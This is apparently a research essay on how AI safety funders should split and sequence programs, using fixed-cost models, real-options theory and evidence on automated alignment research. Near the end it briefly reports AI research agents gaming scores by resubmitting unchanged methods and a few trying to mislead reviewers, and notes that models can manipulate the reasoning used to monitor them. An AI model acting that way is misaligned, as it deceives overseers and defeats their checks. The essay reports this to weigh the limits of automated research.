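De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, found that if information accumulates slowly enough at the start, the first small amount has zero marginal value to any decision-maker, whatever their preferences.

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, replies that the result depends on how one measures information and who chooses it. Whitmeyer measures the amount of information by how far it moves beliefs on average, for example by the fall in Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. The decision-maker picks the most useful kind of information for each amount. Under these assumptions, information never has increasing returns, and its marginal value is positive from the start.

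The reason is that a small amount of information need not mean a small change in belief. By the entropy measure, the worthless ten-point study contains about a quarter as much information as the 20-point study. For the same amount of information, the funder could have had a one-in-four chance of the 20-point result and a three-in-four chance of learning nothing. That gamble is worth 0.03, a quarter of the larger study's value. Whitmeyer also considers the opposite case, in which someone picks the least useful information of each amount, and the first small amounts are worthless from almost any starting belief. Real research is somewhere between the two, since researchers choose their questions with some idea of what would change a decision but can't simply choose a study with a one-in-four chance of a breakthrough.

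For a very small research effort, this argument is as much about which questions to choose as about size. A two-person evaluation team that slightly improves the estimate of a model's abilities will probably not change a developer's decision to release it. The same team might do more by looking for one clear demonstration of dangerous behavior, even if it will probably find none. A lone theorist trying to prove that a popular safety method can't work also has a low chance of success, but a proof would matter. The argument applies less to a small team whose results add to a large body of evidence, because that evidence may already be close to changing a decision. It doesn't apply to work such as training students, which is useful for reasons other than the information it produces.

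### Many lumps make a nearly smooth curve

The best reply to the case for concentration is that the lumpiness largely disappears when there are many programs. A single lumpy program has gaps in what it can produce. For example, it may produce nothing or a full unit, but not half. A hundred such programs can produce half of their combined maximum if the funder pays for 50 of them. The mathematical basis is the Shapley–Folkman theorem, which the economist Ross Starr first published in 1969 from private correspondence with Lloyd Shapley and Jon Folkman. Starr's article *Shapley–Folkman theorem* gives a limit on the size of the gaps in the combined output. Once there are many programs, adding more doesn't raise this limit, so the gap per program shrinks towards zero.

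*Bounding Duality Gap for Separable Problems with Linear Constraints* (Udell and Boyd, 2014) applies this kind of result to dividing resources between risky projects. The method replaces each project's lumpy curve with the smoothest curve that fits over it, then solves that easier problem. With a single budget, some solution to the easier problem falls short of the true best by no more than the value of one project, however many projects there are. That guarantee is useless to a funder with two programs, since one program may account for most of the total value. For a field with 50 programs of similar value, the loss is at most about 2%.

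But the field gets its smooth curve only if somebody decides which programs to fund fully. Udell and Boyd give the example of projects that produce nothing until they are fully funded. Spreading the budget evenly leaves every project incomplete, while funding them one at a time leaves at most one incomplete.

The limit also grows with the number of scarce resources. If money, mentors, computing power and access to models are all scarce, the possible loss rises to the value of four projects. *Frank-Wolfe meets Shapley-Folkman* (2024) confirms that the limit depends on the number of such constraints, not the number of projects, but adds that the guarantee needs a further assumption when projects can take only certain sizes. A security laboratory would be one such project, because it either has a certified facility or doesn't.

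In the fixed-cost model, a field with $1 billion could run 54 programs at their most efficient size of $18.4 million, so it could shift its effort in steps of about 2% of its budget. Being able to divide the money this finely is not in itself a reason to split it between scenarios. If the 54th evaluation program were as good as the first, the field should still put everything into the scenario with the larger weight. Later programs are probably worse than earlier ones, which makes the case for spreading effort much stronger for the field than for a funder with room for one program.

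### Joining forces

A donor with $2 million can't start a program that has an $8 million fixed cost, but may not need to. If others already give a training program $12 million a year, another $2 million raises its output by 0.22 in the model, while the same amount in a new program produces nothing. The fixed cost limits founders much more than it limits donors who join an existing program, and a small donor can join one in either scenario.

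Where no suitable program exists, donors can pool their money, even if they disagree about timelines. For example, two funders might have $10 million each, with one caring only about early arrival and the other only about late arrival. Separately, each can run a program with an output of 0.41. If they toss a coin for the combined $20 million, each has a 50% chance of running a program with an output of 1.39, or 0.69 on average. Each therefore has a higher expected output with the coin toss, despite an even chance of ending up with no program.

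Donor lotteries use this idea. Each participant's chance of directing the pot is proportional to what they put in. According to the overview *Donor lotteries*, Carl Shulman first described the scheme explicitly in 2016 and ran the first lottery with Paul Christiano in early 2017. The pots have been small compared with the cost of a research program. *Donor Lottery*, the scheme's own page, lists a $2 million draw in January 2023 but only $200,000 in January 2025.

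*Donor lotteries aren't worth the effort*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that giving has economies of scale but argues that lotteries are too counterintuitive to attract many donors. It recommends managed funds instead, in which professional grantmakers spend the pooled money. Managed funds are easier to explain, but donors who disagree about timelines have to accept the manager's view, whereas a lottery gives each donor a chance to act on their own. For programs that cost $8 million or more, a private agreement among a few large funders seems more realistic than a lottery or a managed fund.

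### One program after another

If the $8 million is a one-time set-up cost, a funder can also build its programs in sequence. Suppose the budget is $20 million every year and the weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4. The table compares three plans, with the best split in each year that both programs run. Totals come from unrounded scores.

| Plan | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation only | 0.83 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 2.98 |
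| Both from year 1 | 0.43 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 2.97 |
| Evaluation first, training from year 2 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 1.27 | 3.04 |

Setting up the training program in the second year loses 0.14 that year and gains 0.20 in every later year. Setting up both programs at once loses much more, because the funder must pay two fixed costs from a single year's budget. Over three years the differences are small, but each further year adds 0.20 to the lead that either two-program plan has over evaluation alone. A funder that expects to operate for a decade therefore has good reason to end up with both programs, and some reason to start with one.

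The early scenario should usually come first because, as Cotton-Barratt argues, people will have longer to work on the late one. However, *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a short overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that building capacity now might increase the total effort that goes into later risks. A training program builds this kind of capacity, and because its results come slowly, a two-year delay harms it more than it would harm a program with quick results.

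Sequencing helps much less if the $8 million recurs every year, because the funder can't pay the first program's fixed cost once and then move on to the second. It has to wait until its budget grows or the first program finishes its work, or alternate between the two and pay for stopping and restarting them.

### Specialized organizations in a diversified field

Each organization can concentrate on one scenario while the field as a whole covers every scenario. *Timing of existential risk mitigation* concludes that the best strategy for a whole community is probably a mixture of work aimed at different time horizons, but this doesn't require each member to do a mixture. If every program has a large fixed cost, a field of specialists will produce more than a field in which each funder keeps two half-sized programs.

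If every funder specializes, they may all choose the same scenario. For example, suppose 50 funders have $20 million each and all give early arrival a weight of 0.6. If each applies the fixed-cost model as though it were alone, all 50 fund evaluations, and none of the field's $1 billion goes to the late scenario. If returns are roughly logarithmic across the field, 30 of them should fund early-arrival work and 20 late-arrival work.

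This also changes how each funder should respond when the evidence shifts. When the weights become equal, the field should move $100 million, a tenth of its money, from early-arrival to late-arrival work. It can do so if five of the 50 funders pivot completely and the other 45 change nothing. The five should be those that would lose the least by pivoting, such as a funder whose main grants are about to end or one that hasn't yet opened a program.

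## The case for keeping a reduced program running

If the $20 million funder kept a core of its training program in spring instead of closing it all, it would save part of the restart cost should the evidence then shift towards a late arrival. The argument for paying to keep that core comes from real options theory, which values the ability to start, stop or resume a project later. The name comes from financial options, which give their owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something at a set price.

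### Dixit's model of entry and exit

The economist Avinash Dixit set out the standard model in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989). A firm has one project, which produces one unit of output a year at a running cost of 1. The price of the output varies randomly. The firm pays a sunk entry cost to start the project. If it stops, its unused capacity "rusts" at once, so it must pay the full entry cost again to restart.

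An idle firm has the option to pay the entry cost and start the project at any time. An active firm has the option to stop, and it may enter again later. Each position is worth more because the firm can switch to the other, so the firm has to value the two together.

In Dixit's central case, running costs are 1 a year and entry costs 4. The interest rate is 2.5% a year, the price typically changes by about 10% a year with no trend, and leaving costs nothing. Interest on the entry cost is 0.1 a year, so under a textbook calculation the firm would enter when the price passes 1.1 and leave when it falls below 1. In Dixit's solution, the firm enters only when the price reaches 1.4667 and leaves only when it falls to 0.7657. Between those two prices, the firm stays as it is, whether idle or active.

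At a price of exactly 1, an active project earns nothing but is worth about 7.7, because the firm will profit if the price rises and can leave if it falls a long way. An idle firm's option to enter is worth about 6.4. Entering would therefore gain an idle firm 1.3, too little to justify the entry cost of 4, while leaving would lose an active firm 1.3, so neither should change its position. The difference between the two values grows as the price rises, reaching 4 at the entry trigger, and shrinks as the price falls, reaching zero at the exit trigger.

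In symbols, let P be the price, w the running cost, k the entry cost, r the interest rate and σ the typical yearly change in price as a fraction. With no trend and no exit cost, the two values are

idle: V₀(P) = B P^β
active: V₁(P) = P/r − w/r + A P^(−α),

where β and −α are the two solutions for x of ½σ²x(x − 1) = r. The first two terms of V₁ are the value of running the project forever, and the last is the value of being able to stop. The entry trigger P_H and the exit trigger P_L satisfy

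V₁(P_H) − V₀(P_H) = k and V₁(P_L) − V₀(P_L) = 0,

and the two value curves have the same slope at each trigger. These four conditions determine A, B, P_H and P_L.

The gap between the triggers causes hysteresis. If the firm enters at 1.5 and the price then returns to 1, the firm stays, although it would not have entered at that price. Dixit's *Investment and Hysteresis* (1992) observes that real firms hold back until the price is well above their long-run average cost, and put up with long periods of operating losses before they leave.

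Even small entry costs have a large effect on when a firm enters and leaves. If interest on the entry cost is only 1% of the running cost, the firm enters when the price is about 15% above its full cost and leaves when the price is about 13% below its running cost. For small entry costs, the gap between these two prices grows roughly with the cube root of the entry cost, so cutting the cost to an eighth only halves the gap. Davis and Cairns (2015), in *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"*, reach a similar conclusion by varying how much of an investment the firm can recover. If it can recover everything, uncertainty has no effect on when it should invest, but even slightly irreversible investments have much in common with completely irreversible ones.

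Some activities can be stopped and restarted at little cost. Comincioli, Hagspiel and colleagues (2020), in *Mothballing in a Duopoly*, estimate that stopping a shale oil rig costs about 0.09% of the total investment and restarting it about 0.19%. They treat both costs as zero, so their producer compares only the profit from pumping with the cost of upkeep. Dixit's result suggests that this simplification matters a little, since an entry cost equal to ten days' running costs would put each trigger about 6% from break-even in the central case. In AI safety, the closest match may be a program of small grants to independent researchers, which a funder can pause without dismissing anyone.

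### From prices to scenario weights

For the funder, the late scenario's weight takes the place of the price in Dixit's equations. The break-even weight, at which the training program does as much good as the same money would do elsewhere, takes the place of the running cost. Suppose the break-even weight is 0.40 and late arrival has a leverage of 1, so that its weight equals its probability. The table applies the equations to four cases. The last two add a 22.5% chance each year that something outside the forecasts permanently ends the need for the program, such as AI systems taking over its work. This raises the interest rate in the equations from 2.5% to 25%. The weights are illustrations, not estimates.

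| Entry cost, in years of running costs | Yearly chance that the need ends | Entry and exit triggers | Weight at which the funder reopens | Weight at which it closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.47 and 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1.17 and 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 22.5% | 2.30 and 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 22.5% | 1.24 and 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

In the first case, a funder that has closed the program at 0.31 keeps it closed when the weight recovers to 0.40 or even 0.55. A possible deadline makes the funder close the program slightly sooner and much less likely to reopen it, because a restarted program may have only a few years to recover its entry cost. A weight of 0.92 would require near-certainty of a late arrival.

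A core that cut the restart cost to a tenth would lower that reopening weight to 0.49, before counting the cost of the core itself. When time may be short, a core can therefore make a restart worth attempting when it otherwise wouldn't be. This is a stronger argument for keeping a core than the money it saves on a restart that would happen anyway.

The analogy with prices fails in several ways, so the funder should not use these triggers as they stand. Dixit's price can double from any level, but a probability can't exceed 1. If the break-even weight were 0.70, the central case would put the reopening trigger at 1.03, which is impossible. Forecasts also tend to jump when a new model or result appears, whereas Dixit's price moves in small steps that give the firm time to act. Finally, each year that passes without transformative AI shifts some probability towards later dates, and its arrival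 would settle the question at once. Dixit's price has no equivalent to either change.

The running cost in Dixit's model is also fixed, but the funder's alternative improves as the program's prospects worsen. If the weights on late and early arrival move from 0.5 each to 0.4 and 0.6, the late weight falls by a fifth, but its ratio to the early weight falls by a third. The funder's choice depends on this ratio, which is more volatile than the forecast itself. In Dixit's model, more volatility moves the entry and exit triggers further apart.

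The advice about leaving can reverse for research, because discoveries come at random times. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, adapts Dixit's model to a research project that makes a discovery at a random time and sells it at the current price. In Weeds's example, the entry cost is half a year's running costs, the chance of a discovery in a year is roughly 40%, and research breaks even when the discovery is worth 1. Without the random timing, the firm would enter when the value reached 1.31 and leave when it fell to 0.80. With it, the firm enters at 2.36 and leaves at 1.06, while research is still profitable on average. The firm leaves early because a discovery made when the price is low would sell for less than it might fetch later. If the entry cost is high enough, the firm again stays until the value is below break-even.

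Weeds's reason for leaving early is weaker in most safety research. A proof found while late arrival looks unlikely will still be valid if the forecasts change, and nobody has to sell it at that day's price. The reason could be stronger for a test designed for one generation of models, because the test may have lost its value by the time anyone wants to act on it. Still, Dixit's advice to hold on through losses does not automatically apply to research.

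### Mothballing as a third choice

In Dixit's model, a firm has to choose between running and closing because idle capacity rusts. Dixit pointed out that if a project had no fixed costs, its owner could keep it alive at almost no loss by running it at a tiny size, but many projects have to run above some minimum size to avoid rusting. The retained core of a research program also has to stay above a minimum size.

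Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) adds mothballing, in which the owner stops production but pays for upkeep, so that restarting costs less than building again. Martin and Brandão's *Oversupply of Offshore Drilling Rigs and Optimal Strategy* applies this model to large drillships after oil prices fell in 2014. A new ship costs $346.5 million and takes $45.6 million a year to run. Laying one up costs $2 million at the start and then about $5.5 million a year, 12% of the running cost. Bringing it back costs $60 million.

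Martin and Brandão find that an owner should order a new ship when the daily rate for hiring one reaches about $384,000, and reactivate an idle ship at $203,000. An owner should stop a working ship when the rate falls to $69,000, and scrap an idle one at $61,000. In late 2018, the average rate, allowing for days without work, was $113,750. They conclude that an owner should leave an idle ship idle at that rate. Their thresholds also imply that an owner should keep a working ship in service, even though it loses $11,250 a day.

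Fairly small changes in costs or prices can make scrapping a ship better than laying it up. Scrapping is better if upkeep exceeds about $7 million a year, which is only 15% of the running cost, if reactivation costs more than about $85 million, or if the ship would fetch about $55 million as scrap. It is also better if daily rates vary by less than about 30% a year, because the owner is then less likely to see a rate high enough to bring the ship back. Closing a research program leaves little to sell, although it frees people for other work.

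Guerra, Kort and colleagues (2018), in *Hysteresis due to irreversible exit*, likewise find that mothballing is worth having only if both the price trend and the uncertainty are large enough. A funder can't count on a favorable trend, because if it expected its probability of late arrival to be higher next year, after allowing for the chance that transformative AI arrives in the meantime, it should raise that probability now. Its case for keeping a core must therefore rest on uncertainty. A deprioritized scenario may soon matter again if forecasts swing widely, but closing the program is better once they have settled firmly against that scenario.

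Guerra and colleagues also found a range of prices at which the firm should keep producing at a loss and put off the choice between mothballing and leaving. If the price then falls, the firm should leave for good. If it rises far enough, the firm should mothball, because a higher price makes the right to resume valuable enough to justify the upkeep. Zervos, Oliveira and Duckworth (2016), in *An Investment Model with Switching Costs and the Option to Abandon*, solve a general version of the problem, in which the best strategy can take eight forms. They attribute the value of waiting to the fact that the firm can partly reverse a temporary closure but can't reverse abandonment. A funder that can't decide between keeping a core and closing the program entirely may therefore do best to renew the whole program for a few months.

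A size between a core and the full program may also be useful. Takashima, Goto and Tsujimura, in *Three Phased Switching of Operations under Uncertainty*, add a state in which the firm runs at half capacity. The extra choice raises the value of the project but makes mothballing less useful. In their example, full operation costs 2 a year and upkeep costs 0.2. Mothballing would become worthless if full operation cost less than 1.06, compared with 0.73 without the half-capacity option.

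Takashima and colleagues assume that a program at half capacity earns half the revenue at half the cost. That might be roughly true of a program made up of separate grants. But a training program with the $8 million annual fixed cost given earlier would produce nothing on $4 million. Its realistic choices are a full budget, a core that mainly preserves readiness, or closure.

### When a core is worth its cost

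The funder can compare a core with closure using a simple rule. Let M be the yearly cost of the core and q the chance, in any one year, that the funder will need the full program again. Let S be what the core saves when that happens, including both restart money and losses from delay. Each year the funder pays M and has a chance q of saving S, so it should keep the core if

M < q × S.

If the need doesn't arise, the funder faces the same choice the next year. A higher interest rate reduces future costs and savings by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the choice as long as M, q and S stay constant. This illustrative rule is much cruder than Dixit's model because it takes the chance of reopening as given instead of working out when reopening is best.

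Suppose restarting the training program from nothing would cost $14 million, and expanding it from a core would cost $4 million. Keeping the core then saves $10 million on a restart. If it also brings the program back nine months sooner, and a full year of the program's work is worth its $8 million budget, avoiding the delay is worth another $6 million, for a total saving of $16 million. With a 15% yearly chance of needing the program, the funder should pay at most $2.4 million a year for the core, which is 30% of the full budget. With a 5% chance, it should pay at most $0.8 million a year.

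The drillship owner can justify upkeep much more easily. Spending $5.5 million a year lets the owner reactivate the old ship for $60 million instead of replacing it for $346.5 million, which saves about 52 times the yearly upkeep. A core that costs $2.4 million a year and saves $16 million returns less than seven times its yearly cost, so it needs a much higher chance of being used, or a much smaller staff, to be worth keeping.

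S includes only the savings that the core makes possible. If mentors would come back just as quickly without a core, the cost of finding mentors doesn't count. If another organization is keeping a similar group together and would share it, a second core saves little. The value of any useful work the core does while it waits should be subtracted from its cost. For example, a $2.8 million core whose research is worth $0.6 million a year has a net cost of $2.2 million and passes the test at 15%, even though its budget is above the ceiling.

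The chance q of needing the training program next year is easy to confuse with the probability of late arrival. The funder will need the program when the evidence has moved far enough to justify the full budget again, which may never happen, even if arrival does turn out to be late. A 30% chance of late arrival therefore does not imply a 30% chance of needing the program next year.

The current forecast also limits how long q can stay high. Suppose the funder sees a 30% chance of late arrival, meaning arrival after a fixed date such as the end of 2036, and would reopen the program if that forecast rose to 50%. If its forecasts are unbiased, the chance that they ever reach 50% is at most 30/50, or 60%. If the chance were higher, its future forecasts would average more than 30%, and it should already have raised its estimate. A 15% chance every year would add up to more than 60% by the sixth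 year, so the funder can't expect that rate to last six years. If its current forecast is 10%, the chance of ever reaching 50% is at most 20%, and a 15% yearly chance can't last two years.

This gives the core a rough spending limit. At a forecast of 30%, the $16 million saving is worth at most 60% of $16 million, or $9.6 million, even if the core can wait forever. A core costing $2.4 million a year would spend that in four years. The limit changes if new evidence raises the forecast, or if a change in leverage lowers the probability at which the funder would reopen. Otherwise, the funder has little reason to keep paying for the core year after year.

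### Whether option value justifies keeping everything

A funder should keep a program's core only while the yearly chance of needing the program, multiplied by the money the core would save, exceeds the core's yearly cost. This limit addresses the common objection that option value can excuse never closing anything, since every program might become useful again. If a core costs $2 million a year and would save $16 million, the funder should close it when the yearly chance falls below 12.5%. For a more expensive core, the threshold is higher. If better tools cut the saving to $8 million, the threshold for the same core rises to 25%, so a funder whose forecast is still 15% should now close it.

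Organizations often fail to close projects on time. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that an option on a project is valuable because the project can be abandoned, so a company that never abandons anything has overvalued its options. They give several reasons why companies hold on. Nobody can prove that a project will fail, because more time or a different approach might always rescue it. Most projects, unlike financial options, have no expiry date. The managers who run a project also see its prospects differently from the executives who compare it with others, partly because closure may damage the managers' careers. One company that Adner and Levinthal spoke to had a "death row" of projects that it had formally agreed to end but that kept surviving.

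People may also go too far to keep options open for their own sake. *Keeping doors open* (Shin and Ariely, 2004) reports four experiments in which players chose between doors on a screen. When doors threatened to disappear, players spent more effort and money on keeping them open, even if what was behind them seemed of little interest. A small game is weak evidence about how professional grantmakers behave, but it suggests that the prospect of losing a program forever may influence a funder more than the chance of using it again.

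Adner and Levinthal recommend using milestones and strict deadlines to decide in advance what would end a project. They expect companies that really manage projects as options to abandon more of them, and earlier. For a retained core, the funder could write down the estimated saving, the yearly chance at which it will close the core, and the date of the next review. Someone outside the core should make the estimates, since its staff have an interest in a high estimate of the restart cost.

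Option reasoning suits AI timelines better than it suits most business projects. Adner and Levinthal find it much more reliable when the option's owner waits for outside news than when the owner's own work changes the outlook. A small training core has almost no influence on when transformative AI arrives, so the funder can tie its decision to timeline forecasts that the core's staff can't change by working harder. Option reasoning is less reliable for judging whether the program's methods work, because the staff can always propose another version.

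Keeping a core can also weaken a program's position with others. In the oil market that Comincioli and colleagues studied, OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, sometimes gains by flooding the market because it knows that shale producers will mothball their wells. When demand is fairly predictable, the shale producers would be better off if they couldn't mothball. Similarly, if other donors see that one funder will keep a training program alive at a small size, they may be quicker to withdraw their own money. The funder can reduce this risk by making its payments for the core conditional on contributions from others.

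Strict closing rules have a drawback, since a project that fails at its original purpose may lead to something else worth doing. The core staff of a training program for theorists might discover that they can retrain software engineers to run evaluations in three months, which would be useful if transformative AI arrives early. The funder should then judge the retraining as a new program for that scenario, with its own budget, and still close the original core if the chance of needing it has fallen too low.

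## The case for closing programs and restarting them with AI labor

If AI systems can soon rebuild most of a program in a few weeks, the $20 million funder has little need for a retained core. It could close its training program in spring, spend everything on evaluations, and restart training later if the evidence supported doing so. The case for this draws on two arguments made for other purposes, one about the supply of AI labor and one about the uses of unfinished research.

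In January 2026, Forethought pointed out that once an AI system can do a job, an employer can pay for as many equally skilled copies as it likes without spending anything on recruitment. That would remove much of a program's minimum viable scale, which exists largely because people are hard to recruit and each can do only so much. A lone theorist could use AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) to check proofs and search for earlier attempts, and two evaluators could give agents the programming that once needed a team.

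Forethought expects AI progress to be more gradual on longer timelines, and thinks gradual progress would make a long period for using such labor more likely. If AI systems fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, there will be little time to use controlled AI labor before far more capable systems arrive. The case for restarting with AI labor is therefore stronger for the training program, which the funder would reopen only if late arrival looked likely, than for the evaluation program, which the funder would reopen when time was short.

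### How cheap labor changes the value of a core

A core can save less as AI gets cheaper. In the earlier example, it saved $10 million in restart costs and $6 million by avoiding delay. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. OpenAI had earlier suggested that the cost of a given level of intelligence falls about 40-fold a year.

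Suppose AI agents can do 60% of the rebuilding work, and this part costs a thirteenth as much by the time the funder needs it. The table shows how this changes the value of the core, still with a 15% yearly chance of a restart. The shares are illustrative, not estimates.

| Effect of AI labor | Saving from having a core ($ million) | Most the core is worth per year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 2.4 |
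| 60% of the rebuilding becomes 13 times cheaper | 10.5 | 1.6 |
| The same, and the delay disappears | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| 90% becomes 13 times cheaper, and the delay disappears | 1.7 | 0.3 |

Lower prices alone cut the value of the core by about a third. Another year of falling prices would reduce the $4.5 million in the third row only to $4.0 million, because people still have to do the other 40% of the work at the old price. The case for closing therefore depends more on how much of the rebuilding AI can do, and on whether it shortens the wait, than on how fast AI gets cheaper.

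Cheap AI labor also weakens the reason for closing a program. With a fixed cost of $8 million per program, the funder did best by running only one. If AI labor cut that cost to $2 million and changed nothing else, the best split at weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would be $12.4 million for evaluation and $7.6 million for training. That split scores 1.12, compared with 1.02 for evaluation alone. A funder that can already buy such labor should keep both programs open. Closing one makes sense if AI labor can't cut the fixed cost now but will be able to when the funder wants to restart.

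### How much research AI systems do now

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had raised their output about fourfold, though Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower.

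More code does not mean proportionally more research. Kwa (2026), of the AI testing organization METR, calculates from Anthropic's figures that coding agents have more than doubled the output of the company's researchers. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the company's research organization used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. OpenAI also believes it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. The agents' abilities are uneven, though. According to OpenAI's figures from November, cited in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours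 without help and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs. But they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

Two studies from Anthropic look at safety research itself. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. But when the team tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, they found no clear improvement.

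In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents work on ten faults in small models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents reduced all ten, and their methods also worked on larger models and on a test the agents had never seen. 28 experienced safety researchers also spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers received $150.

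The comparison is biased toward the agents because they, unlike the researchers, could revise their methods after seeing the results. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have benefited from luck. Even so, a funder that closed a program like this could probably restart much of its experimental work within days.

### Conceptual work

Both studies gave the agents a score to raise, but much safety research has no such score and is harder to restart with AI labor. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rates ten research areas from 1 to 10 for how much automation is likely to speed them up. Among the safety areas, tests for dangerous capabilities get 5.9 and AI control, which aims to get safe work out of models that may be untrustworthy, gets 5.8. Alignment theory gets 4.0, the lowest of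 the ten.

Theory's rating is low even though it gets full marks for needing almost no computing power. Without that factor, its rating drops to 1.6, compared with 5.2 for dangerous-capability tests. It gets only 1.4 for the clarity of its feedback. The ratings are a rough guide at best, since they combine the author's judgments with those of three AI models after about a week's work.

AI systems are now very good at some kinds of theory, as their mathematical results in 2026 show, and a computer can check a formal proof. But a theorem can be correct even if its definitions don't describe the ways a real AI system could go wrong. Somebody has to judge whether they do, because a proof checker can't.

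AI judgment about what to do next is improving. Anthropic asked models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course. Its best model in November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and its best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Because the researchers had chosen poorly in every case, the result doesn't show that the models have better judgment overall. OpenAI found that more than half of its agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

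Human judges are also needed because agents cheat. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 methods their agents tried. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and a few tried to mislead the reviewer. The team could check the code, the score and the agents' written reasoning, but reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, sees its value for monitoring as "progressively diminishing", partly because advanced models can manipulate it. Chen and colleagues also cite Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that automated research can be dangerous where the work is hard to supervise, because errors get past fallible human judges. A funder that had let all its theorists go would have nobody to judge the agents' work.

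### Written agendas as stored capacity

A program that closes can leave its ideas behind in writing. Vladimir_Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a LessWrong post, that such ideas might help future AI researchers even if they are far from finished. People can direct AI researchers better towards lines of research that humans already partly understand, and would otherwise have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to pursue. Partial progress could therefore be useful even in a field that would take humans decades to complete. Vladimir_Nesov has in mind subjects such as decision theory and agent foundations (the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and act) more than work with near-term uses.

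The post defends continuing such research now and does not recommend closing anything. The only part of it that supports closure is the idea that written work holds much of a program's value. That idea also counts against closing early, because each further month of human progress would give the AI researchers more to start from.

Documenting a program's work is cheap compared with keeping a core of staff, a cost the funder has to justify again every year. The Effective Altruism Forum post on automation recommends preparing detailed research proposals, releasing notes and failed experiments, and documenting how researchers work as well as what they find. If this cost the funder $500,000 once and would cut the cost of a restart by $2 million, it would be worth doing as long as the chance of ever restarting was above 25%.

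The evidence on whether agents benefit from written directions is mixed. In the study by Wen and colleagues, a team of agents that each started from a different research direction improved much faster than a team without assigned directions, which soon settled on a few similar ideas. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 30 runs that started from ideas written by experienced researchers did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. All of Chen's agents had read the same survey of earlier research. When the researchers removed the survey from a run on one fault, the agents closed 21% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29%. That was a single run, but it suggests that a large body of past work may help agents more than one researcher's proposal does. Neither study tested an unfinished theory in a field without benchmarks, which is the case that matters most for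 Vladimir_Nesov's argument.

A flawed agenda could also entrench bad ideas. Charbel-Raphaël raised this concern in a reply to Vladimir_Nesov, though he accepted that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing. He also thought short timelines make long-horizon research perhaps ten times less useful. The agents in the August study could abandon a human idea after giving it a fair trial, which limits the damage where a benchmark shows that the idea isn't working. In conceptual work, agents might follow a bad idea for a long time before anyone noticed.

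### Who would run the agents

Somebody also has to decide to devote computing power to the agenda. In the comments on *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nikola Jurkovic argued that AI agents are unlikely to pursue a research direction that the leaders of AI companies don't respect. Researchers who hope to hand over their work should therefore build credibility and a widely accepted account of why it matters, but a closed program has nobody to do this. Another commenter, johnswentworth, replied that the companies' support matters little because they don't keep their best models private for long, and outside researchers can use them. Lucas Teixeira answered that the companies would still have far more computing power and would use it mostly for their own research.

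Events since then have partly supported each side. Both Anthropic studies used released Claude models, and both teams published their code, so an outside group could repeat much of the work. But Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that many employees at the two companies doubt whether their strongest internal models can ever be released safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If the companies do this, an outside funder would have to restart its program with weaker models than theirs. The companies would probably still use their own models for some safety work. Pachocki expects AI progress to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring, which gives OpenAI a strong reason to study monitoring but much less reason to pursue an outsider's theory of agency.

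Computing power could also become a large cost. In August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI model time a day at public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. By November, some used as much as $23,000 a day. At $7,000 a day, one researcher would use $1.75 million of model time over 250 working days, and five would use $8.75 million, more than the fixed cost of either program in the earlier model. The price of a given level of AI ability is falling quickly, but researchers have responded to better models by using much more of them.

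Most of this spending is a running cost, because a small program can buy a few hours of model time and stop. It becomes a fixed cost when an experiment has a minimum size. The August study trained small models for about 30 minutes at a time on one chip. Chen and colleagues expect that some harder faults will appear only when agents work for days, and that studying them will take many long runs. A program studying those faults would produce little until it could afford such runs, no matter how cheap its AI labor was.

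### When the restart would happen

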